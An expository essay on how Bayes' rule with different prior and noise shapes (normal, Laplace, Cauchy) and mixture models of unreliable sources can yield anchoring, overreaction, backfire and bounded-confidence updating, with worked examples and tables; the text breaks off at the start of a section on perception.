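# Can rational Bayesian updating produce anchoring, backfire and overreaction?

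## Bayes' rule for opinions, and what the three biases mean

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives. Economists and statisticians treat it as the standard for doing so rationally. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began comparing people's judgements with the rule, and many experiments have since recorded where people depart from it. Three of these departures concern how far, and which way, an opinion moves. People stay too close to a first opinion or an irrelevant number (anchoring), change their opinion too much after a new report (overreaction), and sometimes move away from what someone tells them (backfire).

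Psychologists have often read these patterns as violations of Bayesian rationality. Chen and Zaman (2025) dispute this in *A Bayesian framework for opinion dynamics models*. They derive clinging, jumping and backfiring from exact Bayesian updating by varying only a person's prior assumptions about the world and the source. Whether this makes the patterns reasonable depends on whether a sensible person could hold those assumptions. It also depends on how the patterns are defined, because researchers use "anchoring" and "overreaction" in more than one sense.

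### Bayes' rule for an unknown number

Suppose a person wants to know a number θ, such as the quality of a film they have not yet seen. Before hearing anything they hold a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Its mean, m, is their opinion, and its spread reflects how unsure they are. Then a *signal* x arrives: a review, a poll, a friend's estimate. The person takes it to be the truth plus some error,

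x = θ + b + ε

where b is a constant bias of the source and ε is *noise*, a random error that averages zero. The prior and the noise each have a *scale*, a number that sets how wide the distribution is. For the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the scale is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance.

The *likelihood* is how probable the received signal would be under each candidate value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ingredients:

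p(θ | x) = p(θ) × p(x | θ) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution the person holds after updating. Dividing by p(x), the sum of the numerator over all candidate values, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, give an example with only two candidates. An asset is good or bad with equal probability. A good asset has a 70% chance of rising in price, and a bad one has a 30% chance. If the price rises, the posterior probability that the asset is good is 0.5 × 0.7 divided by (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3), which is 70%.

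When θ can be any number, the person's new opinion is the mean of the posterior. The *opinion shift* is the new opinion minus the old one. We are interested in how it depends on x − m, the difference between the signal and the prior opinion.

### The normal case

Let the bias be zero, and let both the prior and the noise be normal, with variances σ₀² and σₙ². The logarithm of the prior is −(θ − m)²/(2σ₀²) plus a constant, and the logarithm of the likelihood is −(x − θ)²/(2σₙ²) plus a constant. Multiplying the two curves means adding their logarithms. The sum of two quadratics in θ is another quadratic, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean sits at its peak, where the slope of the sum is zero:

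(m − θ)/σ₀² + (x − θ)/σₙ² = 0

Solving for θ gives the new opinion:

posterior mean = m + w(x − m), with w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₙ²)

The opinion moves a fraction w of the way to the signal x. If the source has a known bias b, the person first replaces x with x − b.

If the prior opinion is 0, both variances are 1 and the signal is 10, then w is 1/2 and the new opinion is 5. With a noisier source, whose variance is 4, w falls to 1/5 and the new opinion is 2. With a more precise source, whose variance is 1/4, w rises to 4/5 and the new opinion is 8.

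The update is a *linear rule* because the formula for w does not contain the signal. The person goes half-way to a signal of 1 and half-way to a signal of 1,000. The posterior variance, 1/(1/σ₀² + 1/σₙ²), does not contain the signal either. In the worked example it is always one half, so the person is exactly as sure of 5 after a signal of 10 as they would be of 0.5 after a signal of 1. This is rather strange, because 5 lies five standard deviations from both the prior opinion and the report. The person has become fairly confident that their prior and their source both missed by an enormous margin. Most people would sooner suspect that one of the two was wrong, but the model excludes that explanation because normal distributions give almost no probability to misses of that size.

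### How a special case became the standard picture

The linear rule fits what people expect of a reasonable person. In *Posterior mean*, Cook (2026) gives the common-sense view that belief after new data should be some sort of compromise between the earlier belief and what the data indicate. The linear rule takes a weighted average of the two, which is the most obvious compromise.

Common modelling choices have reinforced the intuition. According to Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, economists usually model the pull of the prior with a normal prior and normal noise. Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022), in *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, report that Bayesian learning models in political science make the same two assumptions "almost exclusively". In DeGroot's classic 1974 model of how groups reach consensus, people also update by the linear rule, repeatedly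 averaging their own opinions with other people's.

There are decent reasons to assume normality. The algebra is short, and the central limit theorem makes noise roughly normal when it is the sum of many small independent errors. Chen and Zaman also show that a wide range of other assumptions gives nearly the same linear update when signals are close to the prior opinion, so the normal model works well enough for unsurprising news. But Vaeth thinks theory justifies normality only in limited cases, and none of them covers a source that might be lying, joking or mistaken about the units.

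In *Updating Toward the Signal*, Chambers and Healy noticed that many modellers assume without comment that the new opinion always lies between the old opinion and the signal, because they work only with normally distributed variables. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this. Someone who mistakes the normal case for the general rule will see an error in anyone who moves less or more than the usual fraction, or who moves away from the signal.

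### Anchoring, overreaction and backfire

Chambers and Healy write the new opinion as a mixture of the signal x and the old opinion m, f·x + (1 − f)·m, where the fraction f may differ from one signal to the next. Under the linear rule, f equals w for every signal. If the old opinion is again 0, the signal is 10 and both variances are 1, a person who follows the linear rule ends at 5. A person who ends at 1 has stayed close to their first opinion (f = 0.1), and one who ends at 9 has overreacted relative to the linear rule. Ending at 12 is an *overshoot*, because the opinion has passed the signal (f above 1), and ending at −2 is a backfire, because the opinion has moved away from the signal (f below 0).

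"Anchoring" covers two largely unrelated phenomena. In *sticking to the first opinion*, the anchor is the person's prior opinion, and the alleged error is changing it too little when a report comes in. In *arbitrary-number anchoring*, the anchor comes from outside and carries no information. In a famous 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average guess was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

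Under Bayes' rule, the two kinds of anchoring are opposite errors. Where the wheel stops does not depend on the true percentage, so the likelihood is the same for every value of θ. A constant likelihood cancels out of the formula, so the posterior equals the prior and the correct shift is zero. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects moved too far towards a number they had just seen, whereas a person who sticks to a first opinion does not move far enough. Chen and Zaman and Vaeth nevertheless cite the 1974 paper when they discuss opinions that move too little, so it is easy to assume that one explanation covers both.

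Sticking to the first opinion can be consistent with the linear rule. A Bayesian with a prior variance of 1 who assigns a source a noise variance of 99 moves only one hundredth of the way to whatever it reports. The linear rule cannot make that fraction fall as the signal gets more distant, so it cannot explain a person who listens to mild disagreement but dismisses strong disagreement.

*Overreaction* means a larger shift than some benchmark allows, so whether a shift counts depends entirely on the benchmark. Chen and Zaman use the word for opinions that land almost on the signal when the signal is extreme, and they call this behaviour rational. Their example is a trader who is very unsure what a stock is worth, reads a precise earnings report and adopts almost exactly the value it implies. The implicit benchmark is the linear rule, which gives 5 in the worked example. If the prior has the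 same variance but a somewhat heavier tail, the correct answer can be about 8.6. A person who ends at 8.6 has overreacted relative to the linear rule without making any mistake.

Ba and colleagues instead use the correct posterior as the benchmark, so a person overreacts when their expected value moves further than it would under Bayes' rule with the true probabilities. In their asset example, a person who goes from 50% to 80% after the price rise has overreacted, and one who stops at 60% has underreacted. Benjamin's (2018) survey of the experimental evidence, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, similarly defines "bias" as any deviation from correct reasoning about probabilities or from Bayesian updating.

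A Bayesian with correct assumptions cannot overreact in this sense. The benchmark is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the true prior probabilities and the true likelihood, and the person applies the same rule to the same inputs, so the excess movement is zero for every signal. "Rational overreaction" is therefore a contradiction when the benchmark is the correct posterior and the person's assumptions are true, though it is common when the benchmark is the linear rule. The phrase is ambiguous unless the writer states the benchmark.

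*Backfire* occurs when an opinion moves away from the signal, falling when the signal lies above the prior opinion or rising when it lies below. A move of any size counts, but a person who ignores a report altogether has not backfired. Chen and Zaman apply the definition to the signal as received, before any correction for bias. A person who knows that a source exaggerates will mark down its reports, so a mildly favourable report may lower their opinion. That counts as backfire, even though the opinion has moved towards the corrected report. Chambers and Healy leave biased signals out of their analysis for this reason. Backfire describes one person's response to a signal, while *polarization* describes two people who see the same evidence and move in opposite directions.

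### Being Bayesian and being right

According to Ba and colleagues, standard models assume that people have an accurate picture of their situation and that they apply Bayes' rule to that picture. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

Suppose the true prior and noise variances are both 1, but the person believes that the noise variance is only 1/4. After a signal of 10, they apply Bayes' rule correctly and arrive at a posterior mean of 8, when the correct one is 5. They have overreacted by 3 because of what they assumed about the source, not because of a mistake in their arithmetic. Had they believed the noise variance to be 4, they would have arrived at 2 and underreacted by 3. If the person is certain of the wrong variance, they have a *misspecified model*, a set of assumptions about how signals arise that does not contain the true process. They will keep misreading signals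 of this kind however many they receive, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

Misjudged noise has this effect beyond normal distributions too. Vaeth proves that, for a broad family of single-peaked, symmetric distributions, a person who assumes the source is more precise ends up closer to the signal, whatever the signal is. Two readers of the same economic forecast can therefore start from the same prior, apply Bayes' rule, and reach different opinions because they assume different precisions, at most one of which is correct.

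Outside a laboratory it is often hard to establish who that is. Stoetzer and colleagues describe the likelihood as the distribution that, "in the eye of the voter", generated the poll. Their model multiplies the sample size by a scaling factor, which they assume is the same for all voters and estimate from people's answers. With a factor of one quarter, voters would treat a poll of 1,000 people as though it had reached 250, which doubles its margin of error. In their experiments, people did treat polls as fairly imprecise but still gave them more weight than their own prior beliefs. Faulty weighting and the habits of particular polling firms add to the error from random sampling, so a reader who distrusts the published margin may be closer to the truth than one who accepts it. Stoetzer and colleagues concede that an ideal update is difficult to define once perceived precision and reliance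 on the prior are no longer fixed in advance.

Chambers and Healy prove that for any prior mean, signal and posterior mean, there are assumptions under which a Bayesian who receives that signal would move from that prior mean to that posterior mean. This holds even if the noise must be symmetric and independent of the truth. Any single change of opinion is therefore Bayesian under *some* assumptions, and we learn almost nothing about it from calling it "rational" on that ground alone. The claim becomes informative when someone names the assumptions and gives a reason to think the person held them. It defends the person only if those assumptions were also reasonable.

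### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to drift

Bayes' rule does impose one restriction that holds under any assumptions, so long as the prior has a mean. Before the signal arrives, the person cannot expect to move in a known direction. In the words of *Polarization Is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, an essay by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, "your prior beliefs must match your best estimate of your later beliefs". Probability theorists call this the martingale property. To prove it, average the posterior mean over all the signals the person might receive, weighting each by the probability p(x) that they give it:

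E[posterior mean] = ∫ p(x) [ ∫ θ p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(x) dθ ] dx

= ∫ θ p(θ) [ ∫ p(x | θ) dx ] dθ = ∫ θ p(θ) dθ = m

The p(x) terms cancel, and the inner integral in the second line equals one because some signal must arrive. Informally, a person who expected to hold a higher opinion tomorrow would already have reason to hold it today.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the property with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. An observer starts with a 25% belief that both will land heads. The observer knows that the first toss will move this belief to either 50% or zero, but cannot predict which. The two outcomes are equally likely, so their average is 25%, the same as the starting belief.

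The average in the proof uses the person's own p(x), so someone with different assumptions will expect a different average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, show that, under fairly standard conditions, one person expects better information to bring another person's opinion closer to their own prior mean. Suppose Anne's opinion is 6 and Bob's is 0, with normal priors and noise and all variances equal to 1. Anne expects the signal to be about 6, so she expects Bob to move to 3. With a noise variance of 1/4, she would expect him to move to 4.8. Bob expects to stay at 0 on average. An observer who knows that the truth is 10 can predict that Bob will move only to 5 on average, and will think he is sticking to his first opinion. This doesn't show that Bob misused Bayes' rule. A predictable drift is evidence of misuse only if he could have predicted it himself,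 or if his prior matched the real frequencies, as Augenblick and Rabin assume when they turn the property into a statistical test.

A similar average limits how often a Bayesian can backfire. The product of the opinion shift and x − m is negative whenever the person backfires. If the noise is independent of the truth and the variances are finite, the average of this product over all the signals the person thinks possible equals the prior variance, σ₀². Any constant bias leaves this result unchanged. The prior variance is positive for anyone who is not already certain, so a person with these assumptions can move away from some messages but cannot expect to move away from all of them.

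## How the tails of the prior and the noise set the size of a shift

The rule that a Bayesian cannot expect to drift applies to the average over all the signals a person might receive. How far they move after one signal depends on the shapes of the prior and the noise. In the earlier example, a person whose opinion is 0 hears a report of 10. Under the linear rule, with both scales equal to 1, they move to 5. With the same centre and scales but different shapes, a person who follows Bayes' rule can end up anywhere from 0.2 to 9.8.

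Chen and Zaman approach the subject from opinion dynamics, the study of how opinions change and spread in groups. Modellers in that field usually assume a rule that gives the opinion shift as a function of the signal's distance from the old opinion, and they choose the rule because people seem to behave that way. In the *bounded confidence* model, for example, a person moves a fixed fraction of the way to any opinion within some distance of their own and ignores everything further off. Chen and Zaman instead derive the shift from the signal model x = θ + b + ε, with the bias b again set to zero, and from the shapes they choose for the prior and the noise. They use three shapes for each, which gives nine pairings.

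### Three shapes

The three distributions differ mainly in how fast they fall away from the centre. At a distance z from the centre, with scale s, their densities are proportional to

normal: exp(−z²/2s²)

Laplace: exp(−|z|/s)

Cauchy: 1/(1 + z²/s²)

The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves back to back, with a sharp peak where they meet. The Cauchy distribution is roughly bell-shaped, but it has no mean because its tails are so heavy that the integral defining the mean does not converge. For a Cauchy prior, m therefore stands for the centre. The posterior has a mean in all nine pairings.

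The normal, Laplace and Cauchy distributions are fairly similar near the centre but differ greatly in the tails. Half of the probability lies within 0.67 scales of the centre for the normal, 0.69 for the Laplace and 1 for the Cauchy. The chance of landing more than ten scales from the centre is about one in 7 × 10²² for the normal, one in 22,000 for the Laplace and one in 16 for the Cauchy. Someone who assumes Cauchy noise therefore expects an occasional extreme report.

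The comparisons below hold the scales equal, as Chen and Zaman's plots do. The variances can still differ, because a Laplace distribution with scale s has variance 2s² and a Cauchy distribution has infinite variance. Matching the variances where they are finite changes the numbers somewhat but not the pattern.

### The score: how hard a signal pulls

Suppose the signal is 10 and the person is comparing two candidate values for the truth, 0 and 3. The signal favours 3, since it is closer. With normal noise of scale 1, a signal of 10 is about 10¹¹ times as probable if the truth is 3 as if it is 0, and this ratio keeps growing as the signal moves further out. With Laplace noise of the same scale, the ratio is e³, about 20, for every signal above 3. With Cauchy noise, the ratio is only about 2, and it falls to 1.06 for a signal of 100. A very distant signal with Cauchy noise is nearly as improbable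 under one sensible value as under another, so it provides very little evidence about which of them is true.

The *score* puts this into one number. It is the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood as θ increases, measured at the prior opinion m:

normal noise: (x − m)/σₙ²

Laplace noise: 1/σₙ if the signal is above m, −1/σₙ if it is below

Cauchy noise: 2(x − m) / ((x − m)² + σₙ²)

For a signal of 10 and a noise scale of 1, the scores are 10, 1 and about 0.2.

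If the prior is narrow, the score gives the opinion shift almost at once. Over a narrow range of θ the likelihood is close to a straight line,

p(x | θ) ≈ p(x | m) × [1 + s(θ − m)]

where s is now the score. Multiply by the prior and take the mean of θ − m. The constant p(x | m) cancels, and the prior average of θ − m is zero, which leaves

opinion shift ≈ s × (prior average of (θ − m)²) = prior variance × score

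Chen and Zaman derive this for a uniform prior with variance δ²/3, which gives equal probability to every value within δ of m and none to values outside. They conclude that normal noise gives a linear update, Laplace noise gives a shift of constant size, and Cauchy noise gives a shift that shrinks toward zero.

The conclusion about normal noise holds only while the likelihood changes little across the prior, as the approximation requires. With normal noise the score grows with the signal, so a large enough signal violates this condition. If δ is 0.1 and the signal is 1,000, the formula gives a shift of 3.3, although the prior excludes any shift larger than 0.1. The Laplace and Cauchy scores are bounded, so for them the formula holds at any distance if the prior is narrow enough.

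In the worked example, the prior is as wide as the noise. The formula gives shifts of 10, 1 and 0.2, while the correct shifts with a normal prior are 5, 1 and 0.2. The formula is badly off only for normal noise, because there the slope shrinks as the candidate value θ approaches the signal, and it has halved by the time θ reaches 5.

### The nine pairings

The prior also pulls the estimate back towards m. The log posterior is the sum of the log prior and the log likelihood, up to a constant, so it peaks where their slopes, or pulls, cancel. The pull of a normal distribution grows in proportion to the distance from its centre. The pull of a Laplace distribution is the same at every distance, one divided by its scale. The pull of a Cauchy distribution is strongest at a distance equal to its scale and weakens beyond that.

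Most of the results follow from the balance between the prior's pull and the signal's pull. With a normal prior and normal noise, both pulls grow in proportion to distance, so the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way to the signal, which is the linear rule. With a normal prior and Laplace noise, the signal's pull is constant at 1, so the estimate moves by 1 whether the signal is 10 or 10,000. With Cauchy noise instead, a signal of 10 exerts a pull of only about 0.2, so the estimate moves by about 0.2.

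If a signal is surprising, the prior opinion was off, the source was off, or both. The two errors, θ − m and x − θ, always add up to x − m, and so do their posterior means. Exchanging the shapes of the prior and the noise, along with their scales, therefore exchanges the two errors' shares of x − m. If a normal prior with Laplace noise gives a shift of 1 out of 10, a Laplace prior with normal noise must then give a shift of 9. Chen and Zaman use this exchange to obtain their overreaction models, where the benchmark is the linear rule.

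The table gives all nine. In it, d is the positive distance x − m, and the last two columns use scales of 1.

| Prior | Noise | Chen and Zaman's name for the pattern | Shift for a large d | New opinion after a signal of 10 | Fraction moved for a tiny signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Linear | dσ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²) | 5 | 0.50 |
| Normal | Laplace | Bounded shift | σ₀²/σₙ | 1.0 | 0.53 |
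| Normal | Cauchy | Bounded confidence | 2σ₀²/d | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Laplace | Normal | Overreaction | d − σₙ²/σ₀ | 9.0 | 0.47 |
| Laplace | Laplace | Depends on the scales | d/2 if the scales are equal | 5 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | Cauchy | Bounded confidence | 4σ₀²/d | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Cauchy | Normal | Overreaction | d − 2σₙ²/d | 9.8 | 0.53 |
| Cauchy | Laplace | Overreaction | d − 4σₙ²/d | 9.45 | 0.55 |
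| Cauchy | Cauchy | Linear | dσ₀/(σ₀ + σₙ) | 5 | 0.50 |

Two entries differ from the published ones. For a Laplace prior with Cauchy noise, Chen and Zaman give a large-signal shift of 2σ₀²/d, the same as for a normal prior. This appears to be a slip, because the variance of a Laplace prior is 2σ₀², and multiplying it by the score gives 4σ₀²/d. Their own formula for small signals from a very noisy source, 4σ₀²/σₙ², includes the factor of 4. The same slip affects the mirror-image pairing, a Cauchy prior with Laplace noise. The qualitative results are unchanged, since the shift still shrinks to zero in the first case and the opinion still converges to the signal in the second.

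Even the corrected formula holds only in the limit of large signals, and it converges slowly. At a signal of 10, the formula gives 0.4 but numerical integration gives 0.55, because a Laplace prior leaves a fair amount of probability on values part of the way to the signal. At a signal of 100, both give about 0.04.

The names in the table also refer to shapes that the Bayesian curves only approximate. In the usual bounded confidence model, a person ignores all opinions beyond a cut-off distance. With a normal prior and Cauchy noise, the shift instead rises to about 0.75 at a signal of roughly 2.5, then declines without ever reaching zero. Chen and Zaman describe a bounded shift as a straight line that turns flat. With a normal prior and Laplace noise, that line would turn flat at a signal of about 1.9, but the exact curve bends gradually.

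Matching variances instead of scales makes a modest difference. Laplace noise with a variance of 1 has a scale of about 0.71, and with a standard normal prior it caps the shift at 1.4 instead of 1. A Laplace prior with a variance of 1 and standard normal noise leaves the opinion at 8.6 instead of 9, the figure given earlier for a prior with "a somewhat heavier tail".

### Why the Laplace pair changes with scale

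The log density of a Laplace distribution falls at a constant rate on either side of its centre, and the rate is one divided by the scale. If the prior and the noise are both Laplace with different scales, the posterior therefore peaks at the old opinion when the prior has the smaller scale, and at the signal when the noise does. For example, with a prior scale of 1 and a noise scale of 2, each unit moved from the old opinion towards the signal lowers the log prior by 1 and raises the log likelihood by only 1/2, so the posterior peaks at the old opinion however far away the signal is.

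The mean still moves a little, because the posterior is lopsided. On the side facing the signal the two pulls oppose each other, and the density falls off at the slow rate of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. On the other side they add up, and it falls off at a rate of 3/2. The areas on the two sides are 2 and 2/3, and the average distances from the peak are also 2 and 2/3. The mean is therefore

(2 × 2 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2 + 2/3) = 4/3

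The shift levels off at about 1.33 as the signal gets farther away. A signal of 10 already gives a shift of 1.30. In general, the limit is 2σ₀²σₙ/(σₙ² − σ₀²), which shrinks as the source gets noisier.

If the prior instead has a scale of 2 and the noise a scale of 1, the opinion settles about 1.33 short of the report, however large the report is. A report of 10 leads to an opinion of about 8.7, and a report of 1,000 to about 998.7. Doubling the prior's scale and halving the noise's takes the person from almost ignoring the report to almost fully accepting it. With normal distributions, the same change would only raise the fraction of the distance the opinion moves toward the report from 1/5 to 4/5.

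Chen and Zaman recommend the Laplace pair for fitting data because it can produce a bounded shift, a linear update or overreaction relative to the linear rule, depending on its two scales. This flexibility also makes a good fit weak evidence that people are rational, unless the scales are set independently of the opinion shifts.

### Three ways to end at 5

When the prior and the noise have the same shape and scale, the opinion moves half of the distance, to 5, in all three cases. The person's beliefs still differ greatly from case to case.

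With two normal distributions, the posterior is a narrow bell around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is the odd confidence of the linear rule described earlier. With two Laplace distributions, the pulls cancel everywhere between 0 and 10, so the posterior is flat there and has a standard deviation of 3.2. The person thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the old opinion and the report, but has no view about where.

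With two Cauchy distributions, the posterior has two peaks, one close to 0 and one close to 10, each nearly seven times as high as the density at 5. Its standard deviation is 5.1. The person believes that either the prior or the source was about right, cannot tell which, and reports the average of the two possibilities, 5. That average is a poor summary of the person's belief, and a survey that collects only best estimates would not distinguish this belief from one concentrated near 5.

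The three people's estimates diverge if a second, independent source also reports 10. The person with normal assumptions moves from 5 to 6.7. The person with Laplace assumptions moves to 9.3, and the person with Cauchy assumptions to 9.6, because the two reports agree with each other but not with the prior. An observer who saw all three respond identically to the first report might well accuse the last two of overreacting to the second.

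### Why mild news always looks linear

The shapes of the prior and the noise matter little for small signals. The fraction moved lies between 0.45 and 0.55 in all nine pairings (last column of the table), so a signal of 0.1 shifts the opinion by about 0.05.

The reason is partly calculus. If the prior and the noise are symmetric, signals at distances d and −d produce opposite shifts. The shift is therefore zero at d = 0, and its expansion around that point has no squared term. This leaves a linear term plus a correction of order d³, which is negligible when d is small compared with the scales of the prior and the noise.

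Chen and Zaman also give the slope of the line. It is the average of (θ − m) multiplied by the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as the signal moves away from m. This average is taken over the posterior the person would hold if the signal were exactly m. For normal noise the rate is (θ − m)/σₙ², so the slope is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance. In the worked example this is 1/2 divided by 1, which equals w. The slope depends on the middle of the two distributions, where the prior and the likelihood are both high, and very little on their tails.

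Chen and Zaman state that the slope must be below one whenever the prior and the noise are both symmetric. That is true if both also have a single peak, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a person is sure that θ is either −2 or 2, thinks the two equally likely, and receives a report x with standard normal noise. Their posterior mean is 2 × tanh(2x), so a report of 0.1 moves it from 0 to about 0.39. The update is still linear for tiny signals, but the slope is 4, so the opinion overshoots the signal.

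When the prior and the noise are both single-peaked, models with different tails predict noticeably different shifts only once the signal is two or three scales from the prior mean. With a normal prior and Laplace noise, signals of 1, 2 and 3 produce shifts of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.97, while the linear rule gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5. An experimenter who shows people only signals close to what they already think will therefore find roughly linear updating and learn almost nothing about the tails those people assume. Only surprising signals distinguish the models, and people encounter those less often.

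### What statisticians already knew about outliers

Much of this work came before its application to opinions, when statisticians wanted to know how a single outlier should affect an estimate. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the use of heavy tails for this purpose to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. Dennis Lindley gave a first analysis in 1968, and Philip Dawid, Bruce Hill and Anthony O'Hagan developed a formal theory in the 1970s.

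Dawid's 1973 paper covers this section's case, a single unknown number and a single observation. If the tail of the noise is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the prior, the posterior returns to the prior as the observation goes to infinity. If the prior has the heavier tail, the person instead discards the prior and relies on the observation alone.

The observation drops out only if two conditions hold, and the worked example shows both. First, the likelihood must be flat over the values that are plausible under the prior, so that it cancels out of Bayes' rule as it does for the rigged wheel. Cauchy noise meets this condition, as the comparison of 0 and 3 showed. Second, the prior must give so little probability to the region around the signal, where the likelihood peaks, that the peak does not matter. With Cauchy noise, a report of 10 is 101 times as probable if the truth is 10 as it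 is if the truth is 0. A normal prior makes 10 less plausible than 0 by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the peak has almost no effect on the posterior. A Cauchy prior makes 10 less plausible by a factor of exactly 101, which cancels the likelihood ratio and produces the two equal humps.

A prior with a heavier tail than the noise is not enough by itself to make a person discard the prior when the signal is extreme. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 has a much heavier tail than normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, yet the person always moves four fifths of the way from the prior mean to the signal. The remaining gap grows as the signal gets further away. A normal distribution pulls the estimate toward its center more strongly as the distance increases, so both the prior and the signal continue to affect the estimate.

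O'Hagan's 1979 paper extends the question to several observations with the same kind of noise. If the noise is normal, the person can never disregard an observation that lies far from the others. If the noise follows a t distribution, a heavy-tailed family that includes the Cauchy, the person can disregard the outlier when enough of the other observations agree. In the Cauchy example, the person disregarded the prior in the same way after the second report of 10.

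*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012), a survey of this literature, criticises how the normal model settles a conflict between two sources. The model puts the posterior somewhere between them, which the survey calls "not a realistic resolution" when that middle position conflicts with both. The confident 5 in the worked example is such a case. Heavy-tailed models usually favour one source and reject the other "wholly or partially". Cauchy noise with a normal prior leads to whole rejection of the report, while Laplace noise leads to partial rejection, since the report keeps a fixed influence of σ₀²/σₙ however extreme it becomes.

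O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the proofs cover much simpler models than those in routine use. Researchers extended the theory to linear regression and related models mostly in the following decade, according to *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024). The simple theorems are enough for the case of a person updating one opinion on one report.

This history supports Chen and Zaman's claim that dismissing a report, or jumping to it, can be rational. Statisticians deliberately build both responses into their models because they consider them better inference than a compromise between the prior and the report. They can also justify the choice before any conflict appears, as Gagnon does. He gives the prior the heavy tail because he trusts the data and thinks the prior information may be wrong, and he requires the new prior to give much the same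 results as the old one when there is no conflict. A person who decides that a source has heavy-tailed noise only after hearing something unwelcome from it uses the same mathematics but lacks this justification.

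## Sticking to the first opinion when a report is far off

Suspecting that a friend sometimes doesn't know what they are talking about can be enough to make a Bayesian dismiss the friend's extreme reports, even if every distribution involved is normal. Most people would agree that friends are sometimes this uninformed, even though few could say whether they expect a friend's errors to follow a normal or a Cauchy distribution.

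### A source that sometimes knows nothing

Suppose that with probability q the source is informed and reports the truth plus noise. Otherwise the report is a guess, a joke or a misprint, and comes from a distribution g(x) that has nothing to do with θ. The likelihood is then a mixture,

p(x | θ) = q × h(x − θ) + (1 − q) × g(x)

where h is the density of the noise. Multiply this by the prior and integrate over θ. The first term becomes q × J(x), where J(x) is the density the person would give to the report x if they were sure the source was informed. The second term becomes (1 − q) × g(x). The share of the first term in the total is the probability, after hearing the report, that the source was informed:

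α(x) = qJ(x) / [qJ(x) + (1 − q)g(x)]

If the source was informed, the person should make the ordinary update. If it was not, the report is as irrelevant as the rigged wheel, and they should stay at m. The posterior mean averages the two:

posterior mean = α(x) × (ordinary posterior mean) + (1 − α(x)) × m

The opinion shift is therefore α(x) times the ordinary shift. A more distant report raises the ordinary shift but can lower α(x).

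For example, a person has a standard normal prior and hears from a source that is informed with probability 0.9. An informed source reports the true value plus noise with variance 1. An uninformed source draws its report from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. J, the density of reports from an informed source, is then normal with variance 2, the sum of the prior and noise variances. For a report of 4, J is 0.0052 and g, the density for an uninformed source, is 0.037, so α, the updated probability that the source is informed, is 0.56. The person would move by 2 if the source were certainly informed, but instead moves by 1.12.

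| Report | Shift under the linear rule | Probability that the source was informed | Actual shift | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 1.04 |

The shift peaks at about 1.35, for a report of roughly 3.3, and then falls rapidly toward zero. With Cauchy noise and the same prior, the shift also shrinks, but much more slowly. At a report of 10 it is still 0.2, compared with less than a hundred-millionth for the mixture.

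The person's confidence also varies with the report. Under the linear rule, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.71 after any report. Here, a report of 4 leaves the person less sure than before, because they cannot tell whether to believe it. After a report of 6, they are almost back where they started, because they have concluded that the source knew nothing.

Initial trust, q, has only a modest effect on how far away a report must be for the person to think the source equally likely to have been informed or uninformed. That distance is 2.8 when q is 0.5, 4.1 when q is 0.9, and 5.2 when q is 0.99. The effect is modest because J falls so steeply with distance that it soon outweighs any reasonable amount of initial trust.

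Martins (2008) used this idea to explain bounded confidence in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*. Opinions in the model lie between 0 and 1, and an uninformed speaker is equally likely to name any number in that range. Each agent assumes that an informed speaker is as uncertain as the agent is, so the ordinary update moves the agent halfway to the speaker's opinion. Replacing α with a step function, 1 for nearby opinions and 0 for distant ones, gives the usual bounded confidence rule. In simulations with 10,000 agents whose uncertainty stayed fixed, seven opinions remained when the agents' standard deviation was 0.02, and only one when it was 0.1. Changing the probability that a speaker is informed from 0.7 to 0.99 made little difference, which fits the weak effect of initial trust.

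Martins's formula for α appears to be wrong. It uses a normal distribution with variance σ² for the gap between two opinions, but the variance should be 2σ² because both opinions contain error. Correcting this mostly stretches the distance scale by a factor of about 1.4.

Chen and Zaman prove the weighted-average formula for any prior, any noise and any number of uninformative components, and show that a mixture does not always lead people to dismiss distant reports. For example, a gauge might work half the time, with a noise variance of 1, and otherwise stick at a reading of about 5, give or take 1. A person with a standard normal prior will think the gauge is probably stuck if it reads between about 2.8 and 17.2. They will ignore a reading of 10, but move their estimate the full 10 units in response to a reading of 20. A reading of 20 is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, but less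 so if the gauge is working, because a working gauge's readings have a wider distribution. A person will dismiss every distant report only if they think an uninformed source could say almost anything.

### When eyes and ears disagree

Perception offers a fairly clean test of the mixture model. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth because the brain treats the sight and the sound as having one source. If they came from very different places, combining them would be a mistake. Here the heard location is the first opinion and the seen location is the report, which is relevant only if both have the same source.

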